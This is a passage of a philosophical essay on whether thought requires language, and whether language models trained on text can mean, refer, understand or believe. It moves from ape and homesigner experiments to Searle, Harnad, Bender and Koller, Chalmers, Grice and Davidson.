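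The apes might have followed a simpler rule, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". A later experiment by some of the same researchers makes this less likely. Some apes first learned that a screen was see-through, while others learned that a screen that looked the same from a distance was opaque. The apes then watched someone move an object while a man was behind the screen. Only the apes that had learned the screen was opaque expected him to look in the old place. They had to use their own experience of the screen to work out what he could see.

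If apes understand that the man is mistaken, they grasp the difference between true and false belief without interpreting anyone's speech, and Davidson's argument fails at its last step. But they may understand only that he did not see the object move, and expect him to act on what he saw. The experiments don't settle whether apes think of him as having a belief.

### People who invented their own signs

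Most deaf children have hearing parents, and in Nicaragua many grow up far from any school for the deaf. Some invent gestures, known as homesign, to communicate with their families. Homesign has some grammatical structure, but the children's relatives never master it fully, so homesigners don't share a language with a community.

Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, studied four adult homesigners in Nicaragua, deaf people who communicate with gestures they developed themselves. They had jobs, used money and lived among people who count. When asked to match a set of objects or show the number of objects on their fingers, they were accurate up to three. With larger sets they were often slightly off, as if they were estimating. Hearing Nicaraguans with little schooling did not make these errors. Although the homesigners had practical reasons to count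 and could have used their fingers, none had invented an exact counting system.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested whether four homesigners aged 26 to 35 could predict another person's mistake after making it themselves. In one test, the homesigners chose a plate of four cookies over a plate of two, then found that the four were fake. In another, they matched a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes, then discovered that it contained a key. They then predicted what a newcomer would choose in each test, for a small payment if they were right. None of them predicted either mistake. All four expected the newcomer to choose the two real cookies and to match the matchbox with a lock.

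The homesigners understood what another person could see, how an object looked from another angle, and that a photograph can show a scene that has since changed. Their difficulty was with outdated beliefs, but it is less clear that language was the cause. Among six deaf adults who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language at school, three passed the cookie test and one passed the matchbox test. Among eight hearing Spanish speakers with little schooling, four passed the cookie test and three passed the matchbox test. If the homesigners had been as likely as these groups to pass the cookie test, all four would still have failed it about one time in 16. Their failure also does not show that they didn't know what a false belief was, since no one would conclude that about the Spanish speakers who failed.

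Some further evidence suggests that language matters. Five of the six signers had taken the test about ten years earlier and had not improved despite a decade of watching people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) adds that adults who learned only the early form of the sign language as children do worse on false-belief tests. But a richer language also brings more conversation about why people do things, and we can't easily separate the two effects.

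Spatial reasoning shows a similar pattern. Dedre Gentner and colleagues (2013) studied deaf children in Istanbul who used homesign and had no gestures for spatial relations. The children saw where a card was hidden in one box and had to find the card in the same position in another. They did worse than hearing children who had scored similarly on a different cognitive test. Lupyan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that language transforms thought. A word such as "top" or "middle" may help a child focus on the position rather than the boxes, much as a token helps a chimpanzee focus on sameness. The deaf children could still find their way around, and they might have caught up later.

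### Ballard's childhood questions

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James used the memories of Melville Ballard, an American teacher who had been deaf since infancy, as evidence that thought does not need words. Ballard recalled riding through the countryside with his father, two or three years before he learned to read or write, and asking himself how the world came into being, a much more abstract problem than finding food.

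Wittgenstein discusses the story in section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations*. He wants to ask Ballard whether he is sure he translated his wordless thought into words correctly. He doesn't accuse Ballard of misremembering, but says he doesn't know what we can conclude from such memories about the person's past.

We can accept that the rides made Ballard wonder about something. But asking "How came the world into being?" requires distinguishing the world as a whole from the things in it, and he wrote this after years of reading English. A boy who had only gazed at the hills in puzzlement might later describe the feeling in these words. To show that he had asked the question as a boy, we would need some evidence from the time, such as gestures to his father about who had made the hills. Even that would not show thought without any communication, since Ballard used gestures with his family.

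### Proto-thoughts, thoughts or beliefs?

Dummett would attribute many of the animal results to proto-thoughts, which he tied to a creature's present surroundings and activity. He suggested that they consist of spatial images laid over what the creature perceives. A chimpanzee tracking a grape under a cup in front of it fits this description well. Western scrub-jays fit it less well. They bury worms and nuts, and prefer to dig up the worms after a few hours but the nuts after several days, when the worms will have rotted. Their surroundings are the same in both cases, so they must be using information about what they buried and how long ago. Homesigners fit it even less well, since they gesture about people and things that are not present.

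In *Thinking without Words* (2003), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that creatures without language can have thoughts about the world, including absent things, but cannot think about thoughts. To ask whether a belief is true, or whether it follows from another, a thinker must hold the belief in mind and examine it. Bermúdez argues that this is possible only if the belief is put into a sentence of a public language. He rules out images because they do not show clearly what follows from them, and sentences in an inner code because we are not conscious of them.

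Bermúdez also thinks that "or" and "not" require thinking about thoughts, because they combine or reverse complete thoughts. He therefore suggests that a chimpanzee may instead have a pair of opposites, *present* and *absent*, and understand that if food is absent from one place, it will be present in another. This would be enough for the grape experiment. However, someone who thinks that the keys are in the drawer or in the car seems to be thinking about keys, not about thoughts. An inner code could contain a symbol for "or" that the thinker uses without examining it. Bermúdez's limit is more plausible for understanding other people's false beliefs. The homesigners' results give it some support there, though the apes' results count against it.

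Other philosophers see no reason to deny that animals have full beliefs. Carruthers has argued that even honeybees have them, because a bee can use the same information about where food is for different purposes. By that standard, the chimpanzees and the one-year-olds easily qualify. They also largely meet Dupre's stricter condition that a thought should combine readily with others in reasoning. A chimpanzee combined what it learned about one cup with its guess about another and its liking for grapes. The experiments have not shown that it could combine that information with almost anything else it knows, as Maya can. But this seems to be a difference of degree, and a poor reason to deny that the chimpanzee has any beliefs about the grape.

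Some thoughts therefore occur without language: thoughts about where things are, what has happened to them, which of several places is likelier, and probably what another creature has seen. It is still unclear whether any creature without language has the concept "or", rather than a way of weighing possibilities or matching objects to places. Thoughts about exact numbers above three or four most clearly depend on learning. The Tsimane' speak a full language, but those who know few number words still only estimate quantities larger than those words cover. The homesigners may therefore have lacked a counting system rather than language in general. Reasoning about mistaken beliefs may depend on something broader, such as years of conversation about why people act as they do.

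## Can a system learn meaning and reasoning from text alone?

Chimpanzees and one-year-olds seem to have some thoughts without words. A language model trained only on text would be in the opposite position, with trillions of words but no experience of what they describe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that such a model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Sceptics rely mainly on three thought experiments, about a man in a locked room, a learner with a dictionary, and an octopus. Each needs a different premise, though people often treat them as versions of one argument.

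### A man who follows rules

Around 1980, researchers at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. We can tell that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, and the program could draw similar conclusions. Some people inferred that the program understood the stories.

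In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagines doing a computer program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People pass him Chinese writing, and an English rule book tells him which Chinese symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the writing consists of stories and questions, or that people outside find his answers as good as a native speaker's. He has everything a computer gets from its program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the program doesn't understand the stories either.

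Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He also allowed that something made of other materials might understand if it had the same causal powers as the brain. But he denied that anything understands *just because* it runs the right program. His argument assumes that if following the program doesn't give the man understanding, it can't give anything understanding. How well the program works doesn't affect the argument, because Searle supposes that it answers perfectly.

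The best-known objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He argues that the man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

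This answer is too quick, because the man's ignorance may not settle what is true of the process he carries out. Someone could memorise a chess program and carry out its steps without seeing the point of any move, but the program would still be attacking the queen. Searle replies that the process knows only which squiggle follows which, and not that any squiggle stands for hamburgers, but this is what his opponents dispute. He also argues that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, then stomachs would understand things, since we can describe digestion as information processing. But a stomach can't answer questions about a story, as the room can. The thought experiment shows that the man doesn't understand Chinese but leaves open whether anything else in the room does.

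Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have defeated Searle's argument. His rule book only turns symbols into other symbols, whereas a language model gives each word a position in a "semantic space" with thousands of dimensions. "Shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree", and a word's position reflects many properties of the thing it stands for. But a language model is still a program, and with enough paper and time, Searle's man could do all its arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese. Searle even discusses a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagines the man running it by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. The semantic space makes the systems reply more plausible because it suggests what in the system might do the understanding, but it doesn't answer someone who already rejects that reply.

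### A learner with only a dictionary

Suppose you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition gives you more words to look up. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) to ask how symbols can have a meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who read its output. He answered that some symbols need grounding, a connection to the things they stand for, and he thought perception and action provide it.

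The argument depends on the premise that symbols connected only to other symbols have no meaning. As Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle was criticising neural networks as well as programs that follow explicit rules about symbols. Harnad was criticising only the rule-based programs, and he hoped to solve the problem by combining them with networks that learn to recognise things. He would therefore expect a camera to help, at least if the system used it to pick out what its words stand for, but Searle replies that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols.

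Only some words need their own connection to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress of definitions ends once a learner knows enough of the defining words in some other way. Someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" by sight can learn "zebra" from a definition.

A language model also learns from much more than a dictionary. Its training text includes stories, recipes, arguments and travel directions, which together rule out many wrong guesses about what a word might mean, but perhaps not all of them. If Quine and Putnam were right, one could reassign what words stand for throughout a language without changing which sentences are true. Even a learner who knew every true sentence might then be unable to tell what each word stands for.

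An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick suggests that a few examples can make up for much of this. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how the researchers gave GPT-3, a model trained on text, a small world drawn as a grid of characters and some examples of words such as "left" and "north". The model could then apply direction words that were not among the examples. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole world, but not when they assigned the words to directions at random. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and used the examples to match them to the grid. The grid was also text, though, so the experiment does not show that the model could apply these words to physical space.

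Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that every word needs grounding. Piantadosi and the researcher Felix Hill have argued that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People can learn what a prime number or a quark is, for example, without seeing one. This is a good reason to reject Harnad's premise for some words, but the argument is harder to make for "red" and "coconut."

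### An octopus on the line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry about grounding to language models. (NLU is "natural language understanding".) They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. If the expression is "Open the window!", the intent might be the speaker's wish to have a certain window open. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Hearers do this partly by knowing the conventional meaning of the words, which also has to connect with something outside language, such as the conditions that make a sentence true. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that no system can learn meaning from text alone, however much text it gets.

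In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It does well at small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it writes "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

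Bender and Koller make the same point with computer programs. Suppose a model learns from huge amounts of Java code but never sees what any program does when it runs. If someone then asks for a program's output, the model has no basis for an answer. Bender and Koller acknowledge that this test is unfair, but they think asking a model trained only on text for the meaning of English is unfair in the same way.

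Searle lets the man answer perfectly, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form (the words without what lies behind them) would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This assumes that text contains too little information about what people mean, which is doubtful because people constantly describe what they want and what happens next, as in "She asked him to open the window, and he got up and let in some air." Bender and Koller accept that a model can pick up a useful "reflection" of meaning from such patterns. But they argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. They overlook the possibility that a system might learn reusable parts from text instead of a list of replies. Fodor argued that a finite mind can have endlessly many thoughts because it builds them from such parts.

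In 2019, they typed A's plea about the bear into the language model GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models have done much better with unfamiliar physical problems. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought: The View from LLMs*, asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off unless something stopped it. The answer overlooks the possibility that the roll was standing on its end, but it is still a reasonable inference about a situation that few people can have written about.

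Bender and Koller also point out that children don't learn language from words alone. They mention Dutch children who often watched German television and did not learn German, and infants who learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by listening to a person in the room but not by listening to recordings. Toddlers learn the name of a thing best when an adult is attending to it too. These findings are strong evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, which learn in a different way and from thousands of times as much language.

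### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Suppose a friend, Luke, sends you the message "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If some ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same words, the trail wouldn't be false, because the ants wouldn't have said anything. Luke may know only Peano's name, but he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

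Mandelkern and Linzen use this example in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They draw on externalism, a tradition in philosophy which holds that a word refers to something because of its history in a community, not because of what each user has seen or believes. People who can't tell an elm from an oak, for example, can still refer to elms because they depend on how others use the word. The text that language models learn from has such a history, so Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that when a model produces the name "Peano", the name may refer to Peano just as it does in Luke's message. If they are right, a word does not need grounding in the individual who uses it.

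Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, see a practical reason to want to conclude that a model's words can refer to things. If the name in a model's biography of Peano did not refer to him, we could not say that the biography got his life wrong. But they think the argument from a word's history applies at most to names and to words for natural kinds, such as "water". The history of the word "democracy" does not lead back to an object that somebody once named. "Here" usually refers to the speaker's location, and it isn't clear where a language model is. More generally, they hold that people refer to things by forming intentions, and that words do not refer by themselves. They would prefer to say only that a model's text is *about* Peano.

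The point about "here" is good, but it affects only a small part of the vocabulary. The claim that only people refer is partly a dispute about the word "refer", since both sides can agree that the model's sentence is false because of what Peano did. The greater weakness of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is that this kind of reference requires very little. A photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano, but a photocopier understands nothing. Their argument removes one reason to think a model's words are meaningless, but it does not show that the model grasps what they mean, or that it has any intentions, a question that the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye examine.

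### Could something think without ever having sensed anything?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers denies that thought requires senses, which is a premise of the simple argument that language models don't think because they have no senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to see, hear or feel anything, including its own body, and has no mental images. In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in the air, unable to see and with his limbs held apart so that they did not touch. Avicenna held that this man would still be sure that he existed. Unlike a pure thinker, the floating man has senses, though he isn't using them.

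A pure thinker might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers finds this conceivable and infers that it is possible, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience. Some psychologists believe this even of the concept *two*. Chalmers replies that the evidence about people supports only the weaker claim that *some* concepts, such as *red*, have a sensory part. Even if all human concepts had one, the concepts of other kinds of thinker might not.

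What we can conceive is an unreliable guide to what is possible. A sceptic can say that Chalmers has imagined something that produces theorems and simply called this thinking. But the sceptic must then explain what sight or touch contributes to the thought that one plus one is two. This will probably be hard, given Frege's arguments against the idea that number words stand for mental pictures.

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would miss a lot. It could think about itself, causes and mathematical structures, and even wonder whether something outside it was causing its thoughts. But it could not fully grasp *red* or *painful*, or think "that cup" about a cup in front of it. It probably could not think about Barack Obama either, because nothing would connect it with him.

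If the pure thinker were given language, including sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii" from people who know of him, it could begin to think about Obama, much as we think about people we have only read about. It would still have an incomplete grasp of *red*. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who has learned all the physical facts about colour in a black-and-white room but has never seen any colour. If language models think, a model trained only on text would have the same limits. Chalmers rejects one reason for saying that language models can't think, but he doesn't argue that they do.

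### Why might language be such a good teacher?

The replies so far show at most that text *could* be enough for some meaning and thought. Rothschild argues from what artificial intelligence has achieved. People can combine information about many subjects, such as physics, numbers and other people's goals, in a single inference, which Rothschild calls domain-general reasoning. As of 2024, he found it only in AI systems that had learned from a great deal of language. Programs that had mastered Go or recognised faces were very good at one kind of task. Programs could learn a video game by playing it, but they needed hundreds of hours of practice, and none could pick up a new game as quickly as a person.

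His explanation is that language compresses situations. A 30-second video of very low quality takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while Tolstoy's *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A 15-second video of someone stealing your bicycle takes about 12 million bits, whereas the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200. The video also shows details such as the thief's coat and the colour of the wall, which a system that tries to predict the next frame has to deal with. A system that predicts the next word has far fewer options, and most of what it has to predict is something that people thought worth mentioning. Language can also describe almost anything, unlike chess notation, which is compact but can describe only chess.

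Rothschild argues that compressing information makes it easier to reason with as well as quicker to send. This is a reply to Pinker, who argued that language is suited to communication and not to thought. In Pinker's view, people compress their thoughts into words because speech is slow, but they don't need to do so inside a single head, where thick bundles of nerve fibres can carry huge amounts of information.

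Rothschild gives examples of systems that would prove him wrong. One would learn only from video and continue new videos in ways that required a good grasp of causes and people's goals. Another would learn new games as fast as people do, without any language training. Both are fair tests, but the lack of such systems in 2024 is only moderate evidence for his view. Companies have spent enormous sums on language models, and video may need more computing power or a better method. Rothschild accepts that animals reason about places, causes and other animals without language. He claims only that language makes some reasoning much easier.

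Lupyan and colleagues add that each language is the work of many minds. Few of us could invent a system of number words, but children learn one easily if it already exists. A vocabulary contains thousands of such ready-made distinctions, and everyone who learns the language learns to make them. People use these words to write about feelings, recipes and scientific findings. A network that gets better at predicting what they write must learn something about what they are describing, including which events cause which. Some evidence for this comes from Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement similar to the one in human colour perception.

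Lupyan and colleagues also note that learning to predict text gives models abilities that many researchers thought a system needed before it could learn a language. One is the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in human thought. Rothschild draws a similar conclusion about Fodor's claim that learning a first language requires an inner one. An untrained network has no concepts to frame a hypothesis with, yet it ends up using language well. Fodor could reply that the network has not learned what the words mean, or that it does not learn as children do. But he can no longer assume that learning to use a language fluently requires an inner language from the start.

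It is harder to draw conclusions about people. The people who wrote the training text could already reason, and a model might learn from the results of their reasoning even if none of it took place in words. Fedorenko, who regards language mainly as a tool for passing on what we think and know, could accept everything Rothschild found. To separate the effect of language from the effect of information, researchers would have to train similar networks on the same information with and without language. Lupyan and colleagues call for such comparisons and predict that networks without language could match much of animal intelligence but would struggle with analogies and with sophisticated reasoning about other minds.

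### Fluent language and useful language

Mahowald and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of being good at language. *Formal* competence is mastery of a language's words and grammar, as when a system makes verbs agree with nouns. *Functional* competence is the ability to do things with language, such as reason about a situation or diagnose an illness. Rothschild imagines a system with only formal competence. When asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies, "Birds build nests in many states."

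Mahowald and colleagues found that language models' functional competence was much patchier than their formal competence. Van Duijn and colleagues report several examples. Some models could name a celebrity's mother but, given the mother's name, could not name the celebrity. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. People who understand a rule don't usually do so much worse on unlikely sentences. Other models correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is and then failed to write one.

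Some of these failures have simple explanations. The models answered correctly about the mother and the celebrity when the relevant facts were in the prompt, so the problem was how they stored facts, not how they understood the relationship. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are also much better at the codes, although they still do better when the answer is a likely sentence.

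Lupyan and colleagues object to how Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction. They argue that a model may use different mechanisms to make a verb agree with its noun and to diagnose a patient, but it learned to do both from language. We should therefore not conclude that its medical ability is independent of language. They are right about how a model acquires its abilities, but the distinction is still a useful warning that good prose is not evidence of good reasoning.

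### What a proof changes

The evidence that models reason badly is now out of date. Even the May 2026 version of Rothschild's essay describes them as weak at the careful reasoning that logic and mathematics require. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish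 line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

No one can now argue that language models don't understand because they can't follow a long argument, or because they only repeat what they have read, since there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for them to repeat. Formal reasoning, which Mahowald and colleagues considered a weakness of language models, has become one of their strengths. A model may still be worse at other things, so the distinction between formal and functional competence remains, but language models no longer show a general contrast between fluent language and poor reasoning.

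Searle's argument is unaffected, since he assumed that the program would perform perfectly. The program that checks a Lean proof even looks like an example in his favour, because it confirms each step by its form alone and nobody thinks it understands prime numbers. Finding a proof is much harder, because many permitted steps lead nowhere, but Searle would say that a man could follow rules for that too without knowing what the symbols meant.

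The proof is also weak evidence about grounding, because mathematics is where Harnad's premise was already weakest. Chalmers's pure thinker has never sensed anything, and the first thing he imagines it doing is proving theorems. A model could prove theorems about primes better than any mathematician and still have only a partial grasp of *red*.

### Learning from more than text

The proof also does not refute Bender and Koller, because their claim was about systems that learn from form alone, and the leading models also learn from images and from rewards for solving problems. Bender and Koller agreed that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with pictures. They also considered the objection that public Java code includes tests stating what a program should produce for a given input. They accepted that a system able to recognise and interpret these tests could learn something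 about what programs mean, and called this partial grounding. A checker that runs a model's program and reports whether it worked provides more direct grounding of the same kind.

As a result, we can't judge from the success of current models how much a system could learn from text alone. Older models are better evidence, and they suggest that it could learn quite a lot. Chalmers mentions that two versions of GPT-4, one trained with images and one without, got similar scores on law exams and other standardised tests. He suggests that a description of a picture can give a model much of what the picture would. That is plausible for exams, which consist mostly of text, but exams are a poor test of whether a system knows what red looks like.

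Many models can now also act. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes a file and then can't open it. The model gets feedback from the world on its use of the words "file" and "delete", which the octopus never got on its use of "coconut". But this feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers train the model on it. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents what its words stand for.

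## Does a language model meet the conditions philosophers set for speaking and thinking?

Suppose Maya asks an assistant built on a language model where her keys are. The assistant can read her messages, and her brother wrote that morning that he had put the keys in the drawer, so it writes, "Your keys are in the drawer." Maya answers that she has looked and they aren't there. The assistant replies that it was mistaken and that her brother may have taken them out again. If a person did this, we would say that he had told her something, found out it was false and changed his mind. Whether the assistant has done any of these things depends on what speaking and thinking require.

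### What Grice would ask

Grice explained meaning in terms of a speaker's intentions. For Maya to tell her brother that the keys are in the drawer, she must intend him to believe it partly because he recognises that she wants him to. If she just left the drawer open so that he would see the keys, she would still intend him to form the belief, but she would be showing him the keys rather than telling him where they are, because it wouldn't matter whether he recognised her intention.

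By this standard, the assistant told Maya anything only if it intended her to believe something. We can't use its fluent sentences to prove that it has intentions, because on Grice's account they count as its statements only if it already has those intentions.

But words can have a meaning even when the speaker means something else by them, or nothing at all. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* separates *speaker meaning*, which Grice analysed, from *linguistic meaning*, which is what words conventionally mean in a community. A neighbour who admires a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful" is talking about the wolfhound, but the word "deerhound" still refers to the other breed. So if the assistant has no intentions, it meant nothing by "Your keys are in the drawer", but the sentence itself may still have had a meaning.

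### Can a sentence mean something if nobody means anything by it?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the stronger conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

Their main example is Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but it is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this, so they take her to mean a cricket bat. Most people would still say that her statement is false. If they are right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though nobody recognised it. Intentions also matter for words that aren't ambiguous in this way. Said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker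 is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that every word needs an intention behind it, because sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and could belong to endlessly many possible languages. A speaker has to adopt the conventions of one of them. This doesn't require explicit thoughts about conventions, which small children don't have. Sita can mean the animal by "bat" if she has a concept of the animal, separate from her concept of the equipment, and this concept leads her to say the word.

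The example is convincing about Sita, but she is choosing between two meanings that "bat" already has in English. It doesn't show that the word would have no meaning if nobody chose. Green gives a case that suggests words can have meaning without such a choice. Someone who knows only that the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" is a noun followed by a verb can utter it and say something true, that the dog barks, without knowing what he has said. If dust happened to settle in the same shape, it wouldn't form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Grammar does play a part in what language models produce, so Green concludes that their words are real words with their usual meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the person at least intends to speak Swahili, and that a model needs something else to connect it with English.

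Training might connect a model's words to what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen, using the name "Peano" as an example, defend the view that a model's words inherit their meaning from the community whose texts it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that inheriting a meaning also requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke, who pointed out that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. To borrow the name, he must intend to use it as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the name in a model's output referred to whoever appeared most often under that name in its training text, then when a bank's chatbot gave a customer called Muhammad his credit score, the name might refer to a famous boxer instead of the customer.

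Other philosophers have tried to do without the intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch thinks a model's design can replace it, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use, while Jessica Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough. Both proposals are plausible for old names, but Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald noticed that models also introduce new ones, such as names for the parts of a picture they have made from typed characters. Nobody had used those names before, so the models had no meaning to inherit.

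Lederman and Mahowald compare a language model with a photocopier, whose copies mean something because the originals did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier preserves meaning only by leaving the text unchanged, whereas a model writes new text. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts were otherwise the same as English ones, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, so meaning seems to make no difference to what a model produces.

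But people who meant different things would not normally write the same texts. If "cat" meant *dog*, people would write that cats bark. The texts could stay the same only if meanings changed throughout the language without changing which sentences were true. Quine and Putnam described such rearrangements, which are as much a problem for what human speakers mean as for what models mean.

### Can a model have the simplest kind of intention?

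Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a minimal notion of intention. The model needs only an internal state that stands for one thing rather than another and leads it to produce the word. They argue that it can't have one, for several reasons. The tokenizer splits text into pieces based on how often sequences of characters occur, so the pieces need not be units of meaning. It gives "bat" the same number whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same sort of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing inside it marks its numbers as standing for words. Finally, the model is trained to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

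The point about "bat" holds only at the start of the process. Attention then revises each token's numbers based on the other tokens, so "bat" soon has different numbers near "cave" than near "wicket". If the revised numbers lead the model to write about wings in one case and batsmen in the other, they do some of what Sita's two concepts do. The point about proteins would also apply to people, since a nerve cell receives electrical and chemical signals with nothing to mark them as part of a conversation. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring everything a model does from how it learned.

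Hattiangadi and Schoubye's comparison with Sita giving directions is more troubling. When someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and says so because she believes it. A model picks each token partly at random and may contradict itself when asked again. If Maya's assistant named the drawer on one attempt and the car on the next, with the same messages in front of it, we would have good reason to doubt that either answer expressed a belief. Randomness is not a problem in itself, since Maya may say "sofa" one day and "couch" the next for no reason. But the answers need to agree about where the keys are, and whether they do varies with the model and the question.

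Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the outputs are so useful. They say that we attribute an "ersatz" meaning to them, as we might read a sentence into an ant's trail in the sand. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, we take the word to mean the animal, because that reading answers the question. On this view, when the assistant sent Maya to the wrong drawer, she only pretended that it had told her something, and what she pretended was false. That is an awkward way to describe an ordinary mistake, especially as she could ask the assistant which drawer it meant and get a sensible answer. We would find out which bat Sita meant in the same way.

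### Could an interpreter make sense of the assistant?

Grice's account requires us to establish a speaker's intentions first. Davidson held that we can discover in detail what someone intends only by interpreting what they say, so he would start with the conversation. His interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, and the assistant seems to be both. Its replies fit the facts that drawers open and that people can pick up keys and move them, and its suggestion about Maya's brother fits what he wrote.

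In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start with plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that a system can't do this without a whole network of other states, including beliefs and intentions, so ChatGPT must have those too. Davidson used a similar holism to deny that a dog could have even one belief, because it lacked the others that belief would require. A sceptic will reject the initial observation and say that ChatGPT only produces strings that look like answers.

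Davidson's method also depends on knowing which sentences a speaker holds true. The assistant would just as readily write a detective story in which Maya's keys lie at the bottom of a lake. People make up stories too, but we can usually tell when they mean what they say, because someone who believes her keys are in the drawer goes to the drawer. A system that only writes gives an interpreter much less evidence. If it could also call a locksmith, we could see whether it held off calling one while saying that the keys were at home.

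In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) thinks such a check would find nothing. He accepts that we may credit chatbots with knowledge because their answers are often correct, but denies that they base what they say on this knowledge, and argues that more data and training won't change this. If he is right, we can't tell what the assistant believes from what it says. But it withdrew its claim about the drawer as soon as Maya had looked there, as we would expect if information about the keys was guiding its answers.

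We also have to decide what we are interpreting. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the bare model, which has a precisely defined mathematical function, from the assistant that developers build around it. Maya's messages belong to the assistant, not the bare model, so a belief about her keys would too.

Davidson allowed his interpreter to use only the speaker's behaviour, which may not be enough to determine what the assistant believes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with the American philosopher David Lewis's version of radical interpretation, in which the interpreter may use all the physical facts about the speaker. Lewis's interpreter could examine the model's activations as well as its sentences, and might find that two assistants that gave the same answers differed in what they believed,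 or in whether they believed anything.

### Mrs Malaprop and the epigrams

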